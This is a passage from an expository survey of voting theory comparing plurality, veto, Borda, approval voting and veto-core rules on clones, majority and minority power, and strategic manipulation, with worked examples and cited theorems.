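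Independence of dominated candidates gives plurality a better defence than tops-only does, because it does not mention first places and many people who want second choices to count would accept it at first sight. A supporter of Borda can reply that the number of candidates a voter ranks between X and Y may indicate how strongly she prefers one to the other, and that a dominated candidate is as useful for measuring this as any other. The reply is weak when the new candidate is a near-copy of X, because its position next to X gives no information about the strength of her preference between X and Y.

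### A clone directly below the original

Goto shows that Ching's theorem still holds when the only dominated candidates considered are near-copies of other candidates. If a clone enters and every voter ranks her directly below the original, the set of winners must stay exactly the same, so the clone cannot win. Together with anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, this condition singles out plurality, provided the rule applies to elections with up to at least three candidates. Such a clone is always dominated, so Ching's theorem follows from Goto's.

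The proof starts from the three-voter cycle and adds a clone of A:

| Voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, A′, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A, A′ |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, A, A′, B |

Before the clone enters, all three candidates tie under any scoring rule. They must still tie afterwards, and A′ must lose. If the four places now earn *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ points, the totals are:

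| Candidate | Total score |
|---|---|
| A | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ |
| B | *s*₁ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ |
| C | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₄ |
| A′ | *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ |

B and C tie only if *s*₂ = *s*₃, and A and B tie only if *s*₂ = *s*₄, so all places below first get the same score. A′ loses to A only if *s*₁ > *s*₄, so first place gets a higher score than the rest, and the rule for four candidates is plurality. Shorter and longer cycles give the same result for other numbers of candidates. As in the tops-only proof, the argument also covers composite scoring rules.

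### Why this does not prevent vote splitting

A condition about clones leads to plurality, although the rule is best known for splitting votes between similar candidates. A clone splits the plurality vote only if some voters prefer her to the original. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. If X′ enters and all the voters rank her directly below X, X still wins by 60 to 40. If 30 of X's supporters rank X′ first instead, X and X′ get 30 votes each and Y wins with 40.

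Goto's condition covers only the case where everyone agrees that the clone is slightly worse than the original. In that case, no candidate loses any first-place votes. Votes split only when supporters disagree about which of the two is better, as supporters of real candidates usually do, so the theorem doesn't cover the spoilers a community is most likely to face.

To study disagreement, Goto assumes that a fixed fraction *p* of the voters who rank the original candidates in the same way put the cloned candidate above its clone. The condition now requires the same original candidates to win as before, whether or not the clone also wins. Plurality satisfies it when *p* = 1, and Borda satisfies it when *p* = 1/2 and there are at most three candidates, including the clone. In the example with 100 voters, if Y's supporters also divide evenly over X and X′, the Borda scores (1, 1/2, 0) give X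 and X′ 55 points each and Y 40.

This result does not extend to four candidates. When *p* = 1/2, by the cycle argument, the second and third places must earn the same score, halfway between first and last, so the vector is (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose two voters rank X, Z, Y and two rank Z, X, Y, so that X and Z tie under Borda. After X′, a clone of X, enters, the four ballots are: X, X′, Z, Y; X′, X, Z, Y; Z, X, X′, Y; and Z, X′, X, Y. Z gets 3 points and X only 2.5, so X no longer wins. Goto proves that for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the only scoring rule that satisfies the condition with four or more candidates is the one that always declares a tie.

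### Tideman's clones

Under the usual definition, given in Tideman (1987), *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, a group of two or more candidates, but not all the candidates, are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. The definition does not restrict how voters rank the clones against each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting a clone affects neither whether some member of the group wins nor whether any particular outsider wins.

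Tideman illustrates the condition with a school election. When he was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, against 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If each girl's supporters all ranked the other girl second, Michelle and Charlotte were clones, and Michelle would have won by 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

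In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case among adults. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. The two Republicans together received 61% of the votes cast for these three candidates.

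Instant runoff avoids this because, when it eliminates a clone, her votes pass to another clone if any remains. But it may choose the wrong clone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, twelve voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, A′, B, C |
| 2 | A′, A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A′, A |
| 3 | C, A′, A, B |

Plurality elects B with 4 first places, although A would win with 5 if A′ withdrew. Instant runoff eliminates A′ and then C, and elects A, but nine of the twelve voters prefer A′ to A. A stronger axiom, composition consistency, requires a rule to elect the candidate who would win if the rule were applied first to the groups of clones and then within the winning group. Here that candidate is A′.

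These conditions also affect who decides to run. Berker and colleagues show that under a rule that is independent of clones, a candidate never does better by staying out if her preferences among the other candidates follow the clone groups. Under plurality, she may have to withdraw to help her own side, which gives parties one reason to hold primaries.

Under approval voting, the effect of clones depends on how people vote. If voters are indifferent between two clones, they can approve both or neither, and then the result doesn't depend on how many clones are running. Brandl and Peters use this property in one of their characterizations. But Tideman points out that voters who have a slight preference may approve only their favourite. If all the children in his class had done so, the result would have been the same as under plurality.

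### Under veto, clones help

Veto fails Tideman's condition in the opposite direction. Berker and colleagues note that clones divide the last places between them, which can help the cloned candidate. In the nine-voter election, A has five last places and loses to B, who has none. If A′ enters and every voter ranks her directly below A, A′ takes all five of A's last places, and A ties with B for the win.

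Under veto, a minority can win by nominating an extra candidate. In the election with 100 voters, veto elects X when only X and Y run, since 60 voters prefer X. Suppose Y's party also nominates Y′, and X's 60 supporters divide evenly over which of the two is worse. Y and Y′ then have 30 last places each and X has 40, so the minority's candidates win. X's party can respond by nominating X′, which leaves X and X′ with 20 last places each. Y's party could then run four candidates with 15 each.

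Running several similar candidates hurts a party under plurality and helps it under veto. The incentive under veto is arguably worse, because a party can coordinate on one candidate more easily than a community can stop every party from adding more. Varying how many voters prefer the original to the clone does not help, since veto fails the condition for every value of *p* by Goto's classification.

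### Approximate clones

In a large election, at least one voter will usually rank another candidate between two similar ones, so the two are not clones by Tideman's definition. Delemazure uses two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being clones. α is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other, and β is the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed per ballot to make the two adjacent. Perfect clones have α = β = 0, and with three candidates the two measures are equal.

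Delemazure proves that if a rule follows the majority when only two candidates are running, as plurality and veto do, it cannot handle candidates with a very small α, even if it handles perfect clones. In the proof, 50 voters rank A, B, C, 50 rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. B and C are perfect clones, and only the last voter separates A from B. If the rule ignored such small departures, then whenever a close pair contained a winner, deleting either member would have to make the other win.

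- If A won, B would have to win after A withdrew, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
- If B won, C would have to win after B withdrew, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C won, B would have to win after C withdrew, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

Adding voters to the two large groups makes α as small as we like. The condition is very demanding here, since half the electorate ranks A first and B second, while almost all the rest rank A last, just below B. A weaker version requires only that at least one of the two candidates can withdraw without changing the result. Instant runoff fails even the weaker version for every positive α when there are four or more candidates, but satisfies it up to α = 1/3 when there are three and no ties occur.

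The rules do better on real ballots. Delemazure analysed 1,070 local elections in Scotland, keeping only the ballots that ranked every candidate. None contained perfect clones, although parties often nominated several people. Of the pairs of candidates that at least 80% of voters ranked next to each other, 99.4% came from the same party. For each rule, the middle column of the table shows how often either member of such a pair could withdraw without changing the result in the sense above. The right-hand column shows how often no single losing candidate's withdrawal would have changed the outcome.

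| Rule | Close pairs | Losing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 84% | 68% |
| Borda | 84% | 84% |
| Instant runoff | 94% | 93% |
| Ranked Pairs | 94% | 98% |

These are failure rates according to the paper's caption, but success rates according to its discussion. Ranked Pairs, Tideman's own rule, accepts head-to-head majorities in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

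In almost a third of these elections, some loser was a potential spoiler under plurality. This figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary plurality elections, because Scottish wards elect several councillors at once by a transferable vote. That encourages parties to nominate more than one candidate, which plurality would discourage. Delemazure did not test veto or approval voting.

### Candidates at the top or bottom of every ballot

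The weakest conditions of this kind concern a candidate that all voters completely agree about. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How should we score athletes and candidates*, study rules that rank all candidates. Their main example is sports competitions, where each race acts as a ballot that ranks the athletes.

Removing a competitor can change who wins, as happened in the women's pursuit in the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup. Kaisa Mäkäräinen finished with 348 points and Darya Domracheva with 347. Four years later, officials disqualified Ekaterina Glazyrina, who had come tenth in one of the races, for doping. Domracheva moved from thirteenth to twelfth in that race and gained a point, which tied her with Mäkäräinen and put her ahead on the tie-break. Peter Fishburn had shown that for any decreasing list of scores, there are results where removing one athlete reverses the order of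 all the others.

Kondratev and colleagues therefore impose two much weaker axioms. Independence of unanimous losers requires that a candidate whom everyone ranks last finish last, and that deleting her leave the order of the others unchanged. Independence of unanimous winners requires that a candidate whom everyone ranks first finish first, and that deleting her also leave the order of the others unchanged.

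The biathlon scores, which begin 60, 54, 48, 43, violate the condition on winners. In the women's individual event of 2013/14, Gabriela Soukalová won both races. Nadezhda Skardino had 72 points and Franziska Hildebrand 71. Without Soukalová, every other athlete would have moved up one place in each race, and Hildebrand would have overtaken Skardino by 77 to 76.

Together, the two conditions determine the scores almost completely. When a unanimous loser leaves a four-candidate election, the others keep their places, so the three-candidate scores must be equivalent to the four-candidate scores for the first three places. When a unanimous winner leaves, everyone else moves up, so the three-candidate scores must also be equivalent to those for the last three places. Both can hold only if each gap between neighbouring scores is the same multiple, *p*, of the gap below it. If last place earns 0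 and the place above it earns 1, the next places earn 1 + *p*, then 1 + *p* + *p*², and so on. With *m* candidates, place *j* earns (*p*^(*m*−*j*) − 1)/(*p* − 1) points when *p* is not 1.

Kondratev and colleagues call these the geometric scoring rules. With four candidates they include:

| *p* | Scores, up to rescaling |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7, 3, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) |
| 1/2 | 7, 6, 4, 0 |

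With three candidates, the conditions require only that the scores strictly decrease. The vector (1 + *p*, 1, 0) is equivalent to (1, *t*, 0) with *t* = 1/(1 + *p*), which covers every scoring rule between plurality and veto but excludes those two rules. In the nine-voter election, A wins when *p* is above 5/2 and B wins when *p* is below 5/2.

Plurality and veto themselves fail because they give some neighbouring places the same score. Under plurality, a candidate whom everyone ranks last ties with anyone else who has no first places. Under veto, her presence makes all the others tie, as D's did earlier. But the geometric rules approach a refined version of each. As *p* grows without limit, they approach plurality with ties broken by second places, then third places, and so on, as in an Olympic medal table. As *p* approaches 0, they approach veto with ties broken by the fewest second-last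 places, and so on up the ballot.

Either of the two independence conditions leaves only Borda in the family if we also require that a candidate who wins alone not win alone again when every voter reverses her ballot. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) applies independence of unanimous losers outside this family, to rules that let groups of voters block candidates.

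The refined version of veto fixes veto's worst failure. When D enters at the bottom of all nine ballots, A, B and C tie with no last places, but B still wins because it has no second-last places, while A has 5 and C has 4. The refinement does not help X in the election with 100 voters, where X has 40 last places and Y and Y′ have 30 each, because the tie-break only chooses between Y and Y′.

The medal table refines plurality by using lower places to separate candidates with equally many first places, and so loses plurality's immunity to dominated newcomers. In Goto's cycle, A, B and C tie before the clone enters. Afterwards each still has one first place, but A also has one second and one third place, C has one second place and no third, and B has no second place. The medal table therefore elects A alone.

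## What majorities and minorities can force or block

In the previous section's election with 100 voters, a minority of 40 won under veto by nominating a second candidate. How large a group must be to get the result it wants depends on the rule and on whether its members simply report their rankings or coordinate their ballots.

### Majorities that vote sincerely

The majority criterion requires that if more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, that candidate is the only winner. Plurality satisfies it because fewer than half of the voters can then rank any rival first.

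Under veto, a single voter can block a candidate whom every other voter ranks first, so the rule fails the majority criterion. Suppose 99 of 100 voters rank A, B, C and the other ranks B, C, A. B wins because it has no last places, while A has one and C has 99.

Approval voting can also fail to elect a majority's favourite. If 60 voters prefer A to B to C but approve both A and B, and the other 40 approve only B, B wins by 100 to 60. This can happen only if some of A's supporters approve another candidate. As shown in the section on approval voting, such a result never goes against the majority recorded on the ballots.

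For the vectors (1, *t*, 0), the majority a candidate needs to be sure of winning grows as *t* rises. In the worst case for A, a share *q* of the voters ranks A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A then averages *q* points per voter and B averages 1 − *q* + *qt*, so A wins alone only if *q* exceeds 1/(2 − *t*). This threshold is 1/2 for plurality (*t* = 0), 2/3 for Borda (*t* = 1/2) and 1 for veto (*t* = 1). Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, credit Lepelley and Sanver with the general result that plurality is the only positional scoring rule that satisfies the majority criterion.

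The majority loser criterion requires that a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank last not win. Plurality fails it in the nine-voter election by electing A, whom five of the nine voters rank last. Veto satisfies it, because a candidate with more than half of the last places cannot have the fewest.

The worst case is now a candidate X whom a share *q* of voters rank last and the rest rank first. X averages 1 − *q* points per voter, and the two rivals together average *q* + *t*. If the rivals tie, X loses only when *q* exceeds (2 − *t*)/3, which is 2/3 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1/3 for veto. The majority loser criterion therefore requires *t* to be at least 1/2, while the majority criterion requires it to be 0. Kondratev and Nesterov credit Sanver and Woeginger with proving that no scoring rule satisfies both criteria, even when further scoring rules break ties.

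### Groups that coordinate

The 99 voters who lost to one could have elected A by splitting their rejections. If 50 had rejected B and 49 had rejected C, A would have won because it had only one rejection.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) defines a group's power to force or veto a candidate by the outcomes that remain possible once the group has voted. A group can force X if it can cast ballots that make X win however everyone else votes. It can veto X if it can cast ballots that prevent X from winning however everyone else votes. This section uses "block" instead of "veto" to avoid confusion with the veto rule. Since ties are possible here, forcing X means making X the only winner, and blocking X means keeping X out of the winning set.

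Under plurality, a group with more than half of the voters can force X to win by all voting for X, and can block X by all voting for the same other candidate. A group with half or less can do neither. The other voters can stop it from forcing X by all voting for one rival, who then at least ties, and can stop it from blocking X by all voting for X. The same argument works for approval voting, with each side approving a single candidate.

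Under veto with *m* candidates, a group can try to block candidate X by having every member reject her. If the group has more than 1/*m* of the voters, X gets more rejections than the average candidate, so some rival has fewer and X loses. If it has 1/*m* or less, the other voters can spread their rejections over X's rivals so that each has at least as many as X, and X wins or ties.

Forcing X to win is much harder under veto. The voters outside the group can all reject X, so the group must give each of the *m* − 1 rivals more rejections than there are outside voters. This takes a share of the voters above (*m* − 1)/*m*, and rounding can add one voter. With ten voters and four candidates, a group of eight is more than three quarters but still too small. If the other two voters reject X, each of the three rivals needs three rejections, which takes nine ballots. A group of nine is large enough.

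A group can also divide its rejections to block several candidates. With 100 voters and four candidates, 51 voters can block both C and D by giving one of them 26 rejections and the other 25. To let either of them win or tie, the remaining 49 voters would have to give A and B at least 25 rejections each. The smallest groups that suffice in this election are:

| Rule | Block one candidate | Block two | Force a candidate |
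|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Approval voting | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Veto | 26 | 51 | 76 |

Plurality and approval voting give a majority all the power. Under veto with four candidates, a group can block one more candidate for each additional quarter of the electorate it contains, and to force a candidate to win it must block the other three.

### Veto as the rule that gives minorities the most blocking power

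Baharad and Nitzan used this property to characterize veto, adding an axiom called minimal veto to anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Endriss and Fioravanti summarize the axiom as requiring that every minority group have veto power. No rule could give this power to groups of every size, because four equal groups could each block a different one of four candidates and leave nobody to elect. In Kondratev and Nesterov's quantitative version of the theorem, veto is the only positional scoring rule that lets every group with more than 1/*m* of the voters block a candidate.

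The relevant test of a group's power is whether it can veto a candidate that everyone else prefers. *Scoring rules* (Baharad and Nitzan, 2007) describes a broad class of scoring rules by the size of the smallest coalition that can do this.

With three candidates, veto lets the smallest group block a candidate X. By the earlier calculation, a group that does not coordinate needs a share above (2 − *t*)/3 to be sure of keeping X out. Coordination lowers this threshold only when *t* is below 1/2, where any majority can block X by ranking the same rival first. The blocking threshold is therefore 1/2 from plurality (*t* = 0) to Borda (*t* = 1/2), then falls to 1/3 at veto (*t* = 1).

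This axiom is a more informative defence of veto than the bottoms-only axiom, because it gives a political reason for looking at last places. But anyone who thinks that a third of the voters should not be able to exclude the first choice of the other two thirds will reject the axiom.

### Groups that agree on several candidates

Groups of voters often agree on a set of candidates without agreeing on their order. Kondratev and Nesterov measure what such a group can achieve when everyone votes sincerely. A rule's majority power depends on the smallest share *q* such that, whenever more than *q* of the voters rank the same *k* candidates above all others, in any order, one of those *k* must win. Its veto power depends on the smallest share *q* such that, whenever more than *q* of the voters rank the same *l* candidates below all others, in any order, none of those *l* can win. A lower share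 means more power for the group under both measures. With *m* candidates, keeping out the bottom *l* is the same as electing one of the top *m* − *l*, so a single set of numbers gives both measures.

Under plurality, the share a group must exceed to guarantee that one of its *k* candidates wins is *k*/(*k* + 1). A larger group gives its candidates more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the first places, so at least one of them gets more than 1/(*k* + 1), and every other candidate gets less. A smaller group can lose if it divides its first places evenly among its candidates and the remaining voters all rank the same rival first. A party with two nominees therefore needs more than two thirds of the voters to guarantee that one of them wins.

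The table below gives the thresholds for four candidates. Its last column also gives the share of voters a group needs to keep out one candidate whom all its members rank last.

| Rule | Elect the group's favourite | Elect one of its top two | Elect one of its top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Instant runoff | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Borda | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
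| Proportional veto core | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Veto no longer protects a group once it dislikes two candidates. Suppose 98 of 100 voters rank A, B, C, D, one ranks C, D, B, A, and one ranks C, D, A, B. The 98 all veto D, and the other two veto A and B. C is the only candidate with no vetoes and wins alone, although 98 voters rank both A and B above C.

Kondratev and Nesterov left open whether this weakness persists when voters act strategically. It does not persist for groups that can coordinate, since 51 voters in the 100-voter calculation above can block two candidates.

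Comparing the two tables shows that instant runoff gives sincere majorities the same power that plurality gives them only when they coordinate. Similarly, the proportional veto core, in the last row, gives sincere voters the shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 that groups can reach under veto only by coordinating how they divide up their rejections.

### The proportional veto principle

Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981. Its principle is that a group with a given share of the voters should be able to block roughly the same share of the candidates. Kondratev and Ianovski define the veto power of a group *T* as

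*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m*|*T*|/*n*⌉ − 1,

where *n* is the number of voters and the brackets round up. The group blocks X if there is a set *B* of candidates such that every member prefers everyone in *B* to X, and the group has enough veto power to eliminate everyone outside *B*. The veto core is the set of candidates whom no group blocks. Moulin proved that it is never empty.

Kondratev and Ianovski give an example with five voters and six candidates:

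| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, D, E, A, F |
| 1 | C, B, F, A, D, E |
| 1 | C, F, D, E, A, B |
| 2 | B, F, A, D, E, C |

Here a group can veto as many candidates as it has members. Each voter can block her last choice, which removes B, C, E and F. The second voter and the last two all prefer A, B and F to D. Together they can veto the other three candidates, C, D and E, so they block D, and only A remains.

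C has three of the five first places, so plurality elects C. But C is outside the veto core, so no rule that always chooses from the core can satisfy the majority criterion. The veto rule can also choose a candidate outside the core. Here A and D tie for first under veto because neither has any last places, although D is outside the core. A rule that always chooses from the core never elects a candidate whom more than 1/*m* of the voters rank last. It is also Pareto efficient, unlike veto.

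The core often contains many candidates, so a usable rule has to choose among them. With random rankings and a large electorate, it contains about half of all candidates on average. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) find that deleting everyone outside the core and then running another rule on those who remain almost always violates monotonicity, meaning that a winner can lose by rising on a ballot. Ranking all the candidates first and then choosing the highest one in the core avoids this for suitable ranking rules.

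Veto by consumption is also monotonic. Each candidate starts with one unit, and every voter consumes the unit of her lowest-ranked remaining candidate at the same constant speed. The last candidate to run out wins. In the example, C runs out first because two voters are consuming her unit. Those two move on to E, who runs out next, and then join the second voter in consuming D's unit. B, D and F run out together, so A wins.

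### Between plurality and the veto core

*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) generalizes Moulin's core, which protects all candidates equally, by allowing different amounts of protection. If each candidate's protection equals her number of first places, widely supported candidates become harder to block. The paper gives a rule based on this version that satisfies both the majority criterion and the majority loser criterion. This doesn't contradict Sanver and Woeginger's result, because the rule eliminates candidates in a process that no fixed set of scores can reproduce.

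Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a range of rules between the two versions. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks her among the top *k*. Each voter then casts *k* vetoes, which are processed one at a time. Each veto applies first to the voter's lowest-ranked remaining candidate. If she has any points, she loses one. If she has none, she is eliminated and the veto moves to the voter's next-lowest candidate. The candidates who remain after all the vetoes win. The order of the vetoes can matter, so the results cover every candidate who could win under some order.

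In the five-voter example, *k* = 1 elects C, the majority's favourite. C has three points, B has two, and C's three supporters use their vetoes against B before using any against C. With *k* = 6, the possible winners are exactly the members of the veto core, so A wins.

Kizilkaya and Kempe measure minority protection by a number ℓ. If a group with more than |*S*|/ℓ of the voters ranks every candidate in a set *S* below all the others, then nobody in *S* may win. A higher ℓ protects smaller groups, up to the proportional standard at ℓ = *m*. *k*-Approval Veto guarantees protection of at least *k*.

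The drawback of raising *k* in *k*-Approval Veto is higher metric distortion. Suppose voters and candidates are points in a space, and every voter ranks nearer candidates higher. Distortion is the worst possible ratio between the voters' total distance to the winner and their total distance to the best candidate. With *m* candidates, the distortion of *k*-Approval Veto is 2 min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1. For four candidates, it is 3, 5, 7 and 7 as *k* rises from 1 to 4. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.

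If we compare candidates by their distance from the farthest voter instead of the total distance, the distortion is 3 for every *k*, even though one would expect a higher *k* to help the voters who are worst off. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy open. The result therefore shows that a higher *k* does worse on total distance in return for a guarantee about rankings, but not that it brings the winner closer to the worst-off voters.

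### Minority protection on approval ballots

Approval ballots do not rank the candidates, and filling in the missing comparisons can give absurd results. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with four candidates and three voters. One voter approves B and C, another B and D, and the third C and D. If each voter ranks A third and the other candidate she doesn't approve last, the veto core contains only A, whom nobody approves.

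An alternative, flexible-voter representation, gives blocking power to voters who approve many candidates. A voter is *s*-flexible if she approves at least a share *s* of the candidates. A rule's guarantee at *s* is the smallest share *r* of the voters such that any group of *s*-flexible voters larger than *r* must include someone who approves the winner. Unlike in Moulin's definition, the group's members need not approve the same candidates. No rule can guarantee less than 1 − *s* for elections of every size, because the approvals may be spread evenly over all the candidates.

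Under approval voting, if a group of voters each approve a share *s* of the candidates, a candidate none of them approves cannot win if the group makes up at least 1/(1 + *s*) of the electorate. When they each approve half the candidates, this threshold is 2/3, compared with the best possible 1/2. For example, suppose there are six candidates and 100 voters. Forty voters approve only X, and the other 60 each approve three of the other five candidates, with their approvals spread evenly. X wins with 40 approvals to each rival's 36, even though 60% of the voters don't approve X.

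Halpern and colleagues first weight each ballot by the share of candidates it approves, raised to a fixed power *p*, so that longer ballots count more. This achieves the best guarantee, 1 − *s*, only at *s* = *p*/(1 + *p*). They prove that one scoring rule, unique up to scaling, achieves it for every *s*.

Under that rule, each voter divides one penalty point equally among the candidates she does not approve, and the candidate with the smallest total penalty wins. The penalties add up to at most *n*, so the winner's total is at most *n*/*m*. An *s*-flexible voter who does not approve the winner leaves out at most (1 − *s*)*m* candidates, so she gives the winner at least 1/((1 − *s*)*m*) points. Therefore, at most (1 − *s*)*n* *s*-flexible voters do not approve the winner. In the six-candidate election, X has 60/3 = 20 penalty points and each rival has 40/5 + 24/3 = 16, so X loses.

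This rule is the mirror image of the splitting rule, which divides one positive point among the approved candidates. When every voter approves all candidates but one, it is the veto rule. Like the other anti-size approval rules described earlier, it is unfair to a voter who really finds only one candidate acceptable.

### The case for each kind of power

Supporters of majority power can point to what happens after the election. Kondratev and Ianovski note that a president with a clear majority is more likely to win acceptance and less likely to face deadlock. Kizilkaya and Kempe add that a winner whom a majority opposes could cause conflict. Few candidates ever have an outright majority of first places, but this is no defence of veto. Baharad and Nitzan argue in *Is Majority Consistency Possible?* that this rarity makes the majority criterion a modest demand, because a rule has to obey it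 only in the clearest cases.

The case for minority protection is strongest when a bad result would be intolerable for some members or would make them leave. A group of friends should avoid a restaurant where one of them cannot eat, even if the others love it. A draft of a voluntary environmental treaty is useless if three fifths of the delegates love it but the rest leave the negotiations.

Baharad and Nitzan (2010), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, write that majority rule universally disregards the minority's preferences, and that softening it with a rule such as Borda erodes the majority principle. In *The costs of implementing the majority principle* (2007), they weigh these two drawbacks against each other and find that veto is best for almost any weighting when voters far outnumber candidates. In small committees, plurality and Borda can also be best.

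That verdict is hard to accept if voters are sincere, given the election in which veto chose C against the wishes of 98 voters out of 100. Kondratev and Nesterov instead recommend Black's rule for societies that care most about minorities and instant runoff for those that care most about majorities. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

Under veto, the number of voters needed to block a candidate also depends on how many candidates run. With 100 voters and four candidates, a coordinated group needs 26 members to block someone, but with ten candidates it needs only 11. This is why the minority of 40 gained from a second nominee. Under plurality and approval voting, a group needs 51 members regardless of the number of candidates.

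## How the rules respond to misreported preferences

The coordinated groups in the previous section often got their way by casting ballots that did not match their rankings. A single voter can be tempted to do the same. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever ballots the others cast. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, a rule that always picks one winner and gives every candidate some way to win is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

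Under plurality and veto, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The same is true of approval voting when voters have full rankings of the candidates. The three rules can still differ in which weaker guarantees they offer against such misreporting. Most theorems about these guarantees assume a single winner, with ties broken by a fixed order of the candidates.

### Misreporting in the nine-voter election

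In the nine-voter election, four voters rank the candidates A > B > C, three rank them C > B > A, and two rank them B > C > A. Under approval voting, the first group approves A, the second approves C, and the third approves both B and C. The table shows what happens when one group changes its ballots and the others don't. The veto totals count rejections.

| Rule | Honest totals for A, B, C | Change | New totals | Winner |
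|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4, 2, 3 | The two B voters vote for C | 4, 0, 5 | C instead of A |
| Approval voting | 4, 2, 5 | The four A voters also approve B | 4, 6, 5 | B instead of C |
| Veto | 5, 0, 4 | The four A voters reject B | 5, 4, 0 | C instead of B |
| Veto | 5, 0, 4 | The three C voters reject B | 2, 3, 4 | A instead of B |

The first two changes succeed, because the B voters prefer C to A and the A voters prefer B to C. The two veto changes backfire, giving each group its worst candidate, and no other plan would help either group. The four A voters cannot get A elected, because the other five voters all reject A and the A voters can give B at most four rejections. The three C voters cannot get C elected either, because C has four rejections from the A voters and they can give B only three. The two B voters already have their favourite.

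Under veto, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose that one voter rejects A, one rejects B and two reject C, and that a fifth voter ranks A first, B second and C third. If she honestly rejects C, who would lose anyway, A and B tie with one rejection each. If she rejects B instead, A wins alone.

The successful change under approval voting is also milder than the one under plurality, where the two B voters have to name someone who isn't their favourite. The A voters only change how many candidates they approve, and their ballots are sincere both before and after the change. With three candidates, a voter only has to decide whether to approve her middle choice, because approving her favourite can never hurt her and approving her last choice can never help her. Brams and Fishburn prove that approval voting is the most sincere and the most strategyproof of the single-ballot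 systems that do not use rankings.

Voters can still get a worse result by moving their approval cutoff. If the two B voters stop approving C in the hope of electing B, C falls from 5 approvals to 3 and A wins with 4.

### Two levels of preference, and a third

A voter with dichotomous preferences considers each candidate either good or bad, with none in between, so her best ballot approves all the good candidates and no others, whatever the other voters do. Approval voting is therefore strategyproof for these preferences, and Vorsatz proved that no other anonymous, neutral and strictly monotone rule is. Vorsatz regards this result as an extension of May's theorem in which strict monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness.

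The proof in Vorsatz's 2006 working paper of the same title links strategyproofness to monotonicity and Arrow's independence condition, two properties of the collective ranking behind the rule. May's argument can then be applied to each pair of alternatives separately, as it was by Maniquet and Mongin.

Plurality and veto leave a strategic choice even to voters who only divide candidates into those they like and those they dislike. Suppose a voter likes B and C equally and dislikes A. Under plurality, if the other voters have given A and B three votes each and C one, she should vote for B. If B and C swap totals, she should vote for C. Under veto, a voter who likes only A can reject just one of the other two candidates, so she should reject the greater threat to A. Vorsatz shows in *Scoring Rules on Dichotomous Preferences* that Borda, which coincides with approval voting on these preferences,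 is the only strategyproof scoring rule for them.

A third level of preference destroys the guarantee. Take a voter who ranks A, B, C, and compare two possible states of the count before she votes:

| Other voters' approvals for A, B, C | If she approves only A | If she approves A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | A wins | A and B tie |
| 2, 5, 5 | B and C tie | B wins |

Under approval voting, a voter with three levels of preference gains from knowing or guessing how others have voted, because her best ballot depends on theirs. Counting the approvals differently would not solve this. With three candidates, three levels of preference make a complete ranking, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that must pick one winner. Vorsatz proves a similar limit for Borda. With at least three voters, the dichotomous preferences are the unique largest set on which Borda is strategyproof,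 among sets of preferences that meet a richness condition.

### Voters who know only what is possible

Strategyproofness protects against manipulation even by a voter who knows every other ballot. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a weaker standard for voters who know only which results each of their own ballots could produce, and nothing about how others vote. A false ballot is an obvious manipulation if its worst possible result is better for the voter than the worst from an honest ballot, or if its best possible result is better than the best from an honest ballot.

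Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, applied this standard to elections with at least three voters and three candidates. Plurality always passes. If all the other voters name the same candidate, that candidate wins whatever the remaining voter does, so every ballot leaves every result possible and no lie can improve the best or the worst case. The same reasoning covers approval voting. Aziz and Lam show that Borda and the Dowdall rule pass too. The Dowdall rule, a version of which is used in Nauru, gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

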